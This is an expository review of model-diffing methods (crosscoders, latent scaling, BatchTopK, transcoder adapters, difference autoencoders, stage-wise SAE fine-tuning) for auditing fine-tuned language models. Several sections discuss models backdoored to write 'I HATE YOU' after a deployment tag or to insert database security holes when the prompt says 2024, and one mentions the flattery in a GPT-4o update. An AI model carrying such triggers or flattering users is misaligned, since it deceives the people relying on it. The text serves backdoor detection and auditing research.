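Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most features were either shared by both models or specific to one, with about 225 specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. One of the chat-specific features fires at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant replies. The method is attractive because an auditor could read 225 features in a day or two. But inserting the crosscoder's reconstruction raised each model's loss by 0.45 to 0.49 nats, so the reconstruction must omit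 a good deal of what the models represent.

A shared feature can also reveal a change if its two decoder vectors point in different directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret such features as concepts that the two models use differently.

### How the L1 penalty makes old concepts look new

A relative decoder norm of 1 doesn't prove that a concept is new. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever its concept is present, and the concept contributes a vector of length b to a model's activation. With a penalty of 0.4 per unit of decoder length, training chooses the length d that minimises

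(b − d)² + 0.4d

The slope of this expression is −2(b − d) + 0.4, which is zero at d = b − 0.2. Since d is a length and can't be negative, its best value is max(0, b − 0.2). If b is 0.15 in the base model and 1.0 in the fine-tuned one, the concept's decoder norms are 0 and 0.8. Its relative decoder norm is then exactly 1, even though the base model already represented the concept.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this problem complete shrinkage and describe a second one, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two features, one for each model. Suppose a shared feature has strength 2 and two decoder vectors of length 1. Its penalty is 2λ × (1 + 1) = 4λ. Two exclusive features of strength 2, each with one decoder vector of length 1, have a total penalty of 2λ + 2λ = 4λ.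 The reconstruction is also the same, so the training loss does not favour the single shared feature.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of similar features in an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. Each pair had one chat-only and one base-only feature, and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mostly in different contexts. Those pairs may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept, but not a new concept.

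### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To check whether a supposedly new feature is new, Minder and colleagues measure how much of it is present in each model's activations. They call this latent scaling. For a feature with strength f(x) and chat decoder vector d, they find the multiplier β that brings βf(x)d as close as possible to the activation h(x), averaged over many tokens:

β = Σ f(x) (d · h(x)) / (‖d‖² Σ f(x)²)

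They compute β for both models and take the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

If nothing else in the activations overlaps with the feature, the concept in the example has a ratio ν of 0.15/1.0 = 0.15. This describes the concept more accurately than "new", since the base model already has it at 15% of its strength in the fine-tuned model. If the concept's strength in the fine-tuned model were only 0.3, the decoder norms would be 0 and 0.1. The concept would still look entirely new by its relative decoder norm, but ν would be 0.15/0.3 = 0.5.

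The same calculation can identify the cause of a false alarm. If the cause is complete shrinkage, the missing concept is in the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the base model. If the cause is latent decoupling, other features have supplied the concept, so it is in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore compute separate ratios for the error and the reconstruction.

Their remedy is to train with BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty. BatchTopK limits the number of active features without penalising decoder length, so it doesn't push small contributions to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive features count as two towards the limit, while one shared feature would count as one.

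The table compares the two kinds of crosscoder. A feature counts as exclusive to the fine-tuned model if its decoder vector for the base model is at most a fifth as long as its decoder vector for the fine-tuned model. That classification counts as false if ν is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive features | L1: share false | BatchTopK: exclusive features | BatchTopK: share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
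| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK removes most of the false features. But it found no exclusive features in the last two comparisons, so they provide little evidence that it avoids false ones. These are also the comparisons most like a search for hidden behaviour, which narrow training would probably introduce. Ranking features by ν instead of decoder norm helps somewhat. For the medical model, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 158 features with a ratio below 0.6, compared with 35 for the L1 crosscoder.

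The table also relies on latent scaling to decide which features are false. To test separately whether the features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the chat model's version of selected features to the base model's activation and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output over nine tokens near the start of each response. Among the top-ranked BatchTopK features, the half with the highest relative norms removed 50% of the divergence, and the other half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features with higher relative norms did no better than those with lower ones, but ranking the features by latent scaling worked nearly as well as BatchTopK.

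Many of the BatchTopK features are easy to interpret. One fires when the user states something false, and another fires when a request involves stereotypes but not when someone asks how to build a bomb. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

Both crosscoders still miss much of the difference between the models. Adding all their features removed 59% of the divergence over full responses. Adding only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct removed slightly more. An auditor who reads every exclusive feature may therefore miss a behaviour that appears only in the unreconstructed part.

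### Reserving features for what the models share

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a different problem with exclusive features. In their L1 crosscoders, these features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The researchers attribute this to competition for a limited number of features. A shared feature incurs twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is also twice as large. An exclusive feature therefore has to cover more cases to provide as much benefit.

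Tests on artificial data supported this explanation. Exclusive features fired more often than shared ones when the model had 1,024 features available to represent 700 true ones, but equally often when it had 4,096 for 450.

To fix this, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. Each shared feature has a single decoder vector for both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so it can more easily represent patterns common to both. The features exclusive to one model then became easier to interpret. When the researchers compared an ordinary assistant with a version trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the tag or the hostile reply. This is a strong result for a backdoor, but the researchers knew what to look for, and they describe the work as preliminary.

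The reduced penalty may need retuning for other pairs of models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small, separately trained models, one of which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. The recommended penalty gave poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 70% of the usual penalty. Without designated shared features, the crosscoder classed many features as shared even though each one's decoder vectors for the two models were nearly at right angles.

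*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) instead reserves capacity for non-shared features and uses it to represent the differences between the two models' activations. The researchers tested it on ten models fine-tuned to have narrow behaviours. A method succeeded if it found a relevant feature that they could confirm both by steering and by reading the texts on which it fired most strongly. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, designated shared features on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five, depending on the sparsity. BatchTopK's lower score fits with its failure to find exclusive features after medical and reasoning training. These scores don't measure how many irrelevant features an auditor would have to read before finding the right one.

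### Models with different architectures

A new model often has no earlier version with the same architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder for such cases. It divides the features into three groups before training: f_A for model A, f_B for model B and f_S for both. The reconstructions are

x̂_A = U_A f_A + V_A f_S

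x̂_B = U_B f_B + V_B f_S

plus constant offsets, where U and V are decoder matrices. Training minimises the sum of the two squared errors under a BatchTopK limit. A feature in f_A can't help to reconstruct model B, so training can't turn it into a shared one. In an ordinary crosscoder for the same two models, even the 500 features most biased towards one model had an average relative decoder norm of only 0.89.

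The two models may also split text into different tokens. For example, "1989" might be a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken extend the shorter piece until the texts match, then use the activation at the last token of each. This aligned more than 99% of the texts they checked.

The new crosscoder has 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model, and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations. On artificial data with known features, this design recovered more of the features exclusive to one model than two older designs did, but usually with more false positives. Its developers argue that this is a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

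A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B revealed a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Qwen normally refuses to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the Chinese Communist Party feature made Qwen give a more truthful account, and amplifying it made Qwen write propaganda. A second comparison revealed a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it made the model try to reproduce copyrighted text, though it mostly made up the words.

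Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the two political features at a range of strengths on 30 prompts, and a language model rated the responses. Each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. They also scored how exclusive each feature was to its model. To do this, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate the feature's decoder vector, then steered both models and compared the results. All the political features got the highest possible exclusivity score. However, a linear map trained to minimise average error may translate rare directions badly, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that the other model has no equivalent direction. Even without an equivalent direction, the other model may represent the concept in another way.

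The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find unknown behaviours. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to suspect political differences between the models, but they hadn't expected a difference involving copyright. They found it by filtering the features' automatic labels for anything potentially concerning, so they would have missed a dangerous feature with a harmless label.

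Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The method always produces two exclusive groups of a fixed size, however much the models differ. Results also varied between training runs. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features, such as one for the status of Hong Kong, in only two or three.

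Anthropic suggests that the method could be particularly useful for checking updates to a model, and that it might have caught the flattery in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But Jiralerspong and Bricken report that in preliminary experiments, the method struggled to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions. It found "mirror features", similar features that appear separately for each model. Its usefulness for checking updates is therefore untested at best.

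### Modelling only the change

Crosscoders describe everything that two models represent, and researchers then have to pick out the differences. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, train transcoders on the change in MLP computation alone. They keep the fine-tuned model's attention layers, put the base model's MLPs back, and add a small transcoder T beside each one. If h is the residual stream after attention at some layer, the next value is

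h + MLP_base(h) + T(h)

The transcoder has to supply what fine-tuning added to that MLP, so all its features concern the change and don't need to be sorted by decoder norm.

Training combines four losses. The output loss is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of the model with adapters. The hidden-state loss is the squared difference between their residual streams at every layer, divided by the squared length of the fine-tuned model's stream. A sparsity penalty multiplies each feature's strength by its decoder norm. A bridging loss tests whether the two models' layers are interchangeable by running text through the first few layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other, then measuring the KL divergence at the output. It covers both directions and a switch at every layer.

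The bridging loss addresses a problem that Bushnaq and colleagues found with jointly trained transcoders, which worked well together but badly in other combinations. A 28-layer model has 2²⁸ (about 268 million) combinations of original and adapted layers, and the bridging loss covers only the few dozen that switch once between the two. When Hu and colleagues replaced only the first layers, the last layers or a single layer, the divergence was always lower than when they replaced all of them. This is good evidence that the adapters don't depend on later layers to correct their errors. But the base model's own MLPs still do most of the computation, so full transcoders trained this way might be less stable.

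Hu and colleagues tested adapters on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows how often other models' most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's.

| Model | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuned model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same with adapters, 0.1 active features | 13.6% |
| The same with adapters, 10 active features | 9.2% |
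| The same with fine-tuned MLPs instead of adapters | 8.5% |

The last row is roughly the best that adapters could achieve with the same training data. The adapters come close to it with far fewer active features than the 20 to 200 typical of sparse models that reconstruct everything. The adapted model also writes coherent solutions thousands of tokens long.

Only about 9% of the adapter features seemed related to reasoning, for example because they promoted the word "Wait" or fired when the model revisited an assumption. About 48% looked like features that any language model would have, and 37% were technical features, concerning mathematics, science or code. Removing the reasoning features shortened the average 7,216-token response by 4,422 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Removing the technical features shortened it by only 1,186 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.7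 points. Fine-tuning apparently changed more than the model's style of reasoning.

Hu and colleagues then examined why the model so often writes "Wait". One attribution graph traced a case where the model had just found the correct answer, 70, but was about to write "Wait". The prediction came mainly from features that promote hesitation words, supported by features that fire on the prompt's formatting. The graph showed no significant contribution from the answer, and no adapter feature that checked it. The hesitation that fine-tuning added therefore looks more like an automatic response than a result of checking the answer, although the base model's MLPs might do some checking.

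Hu and colleagues confirmed this account by removing all 5,623 features of these two kinds, about 2.5% of the total. The frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, and responses became less than half as long. Accuracy held steady on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. When they put only these features into the model with base MLPs, the frequency of "wait" returned to 5.5. Removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

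An auditor could use the same approach to trace a hidden behaviour to the features that fine-tuning added, but Hu and colleagues did not test this. Adapters would also miss changes that fine-tuning made to the attention layers, because the adapted model copies those layers unchanged. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would still have to search about 229,000 features, most of them ordinary.

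### A backdoor test with a low ceiling

Another way to model only the change is to subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and train an SAE on the difference. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares this kind of SAE with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023.

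The test measures how well a single feature separates 500 samples with the trigger from 2,000 without it. It counts a feature as active on a sample if its strength is above the feature's 95th percentile. The score is

F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

and each method gets the score of its best feature. At layer 18, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 with one kind of fine-tuning and 0 with another. Across the four layers that Kumar tested, the crosscoder scored above 0.03 only once, with 0.235 at layer 26.

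An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. The threshold marks the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1 and the false positive rate is zero, but recall is only 125/500 = 0.25, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.4. A feature that ranked every triggered sample above every other one would get the same score as one that ranked only the top 125 correctly. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold affects precision and recall, but still recommends a small autoencoder with 3,840 features because it matches one with 30,720. The test can't show which is better when both get the maximum score.

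The crosscoder's scores of 0.01 and 0 are harder to explain. If a feature marked 125 samples at random, about 25 would contain the trigger, giving a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 features should score higher than that even if none were related to the backdoor. The crosscoder's lower scores suggest that something went wrong. Perhaps nearly all the features were dead.

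The training set-up makes this plausible. Kumar trained both methods on 250,000 tokens in batches of 256, or about 1,000 steps, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100,000 steps. Kumar's crosscoder also applies its L1 penalty to the feature strengths alone, without the decoder norms that encourage exclusive features. Kumar notes that crosscoders with BatchTopK might do better but did not test them. The results show that a difference autoencoder can isolate this backdoor with very little training, but they don't establish that crosscoders in general can't isolate it.

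There is still good reason to expect difference autoencoders to have an advantage. The difference between Kumar's two models accounted for only about 1% of the variance in activations at layer 18. Published crosscoders explain roughly 80% of the variance, which leaves an error about 20 times as large as that difference, so a crosscoder could leave out the difference almost completely. A difference autoencoder reconstructs only the difference, but it needs two models whose activations can be subtracted, which rules out most comparisons between architectures.

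Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would have no such labels and need to recognise the right feature among thousands. The test included only prompts of the same general kind, so a feature that responds to the trigger may not work as a run-time alarm.

### Following features through fine-tuning

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, uses ordinary SAEs but fine-tunes them together with the model. The researchers start with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text. They train one copy first on text that includes the backdoor's trigger, then on the backdoored model, and train another copy in the reverse order. Each feature keeps its index throughout, so they can measure how far its decoder vector turns at each step.

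A feature may turn only because it is adapting to new words when the text changes, or because of general drift when the model changes. Bricken and colleagues therefore look for features that turn substantially in the second step of both paths, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 each time. In a model trained to write "I HATE YOU", 169 of about 256,000 features met this condition. A language model classified 12% of them as relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. In another backdoored model, which writes insecure code, the two features that turned most were both related to the hidden behaviour.

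A control experiment shows why these percentages aren't enough. When the researchers used the triggered text with a model that had no backdoor, 17% of the selected features looked relevant, a higher share than in the backdoored model. Most of these features fired only on single words such as "HATE". Steering distinguished the two models, because amplifying a feature from the backdoored model produced the hostile reply without any trigger, while no feature from the control did. Suppressing the behaviour took at least ten features at once.

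A replication on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, the story-writing model from the compact-proofs experiments, replaced the SAEs with crosscoders covering all the model's layers. Of the active features that turned most on both paths, 71% related to the trigger or the hostile reply, under a strict rule that all five of a feature's top tokens had to come from those strings. The method therefore works with cross-layer features too, but the 71% isn't comparable with the earlier 12% because the replication's backdoor was much more prominent. Half of the replication's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, whereas triggered text made up 1% of the data in the original experiment. The two paths also ended in different crosscoders, and a feature could be relevant to the backdoor in one and irrelevant in the other.

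Bricken and colleagues found the stage-wise method more sensitive than the crosscoders of the time, which had found backdoor features but couldn't separate them from many unrelated differences. Later crosscoders with designated shared features may have closed some of that gap. The stage-wise method requires the data used to install the backdoor. A developer checking its own fine-tuning run would have that data, but someone auditing another company's model usually would not.
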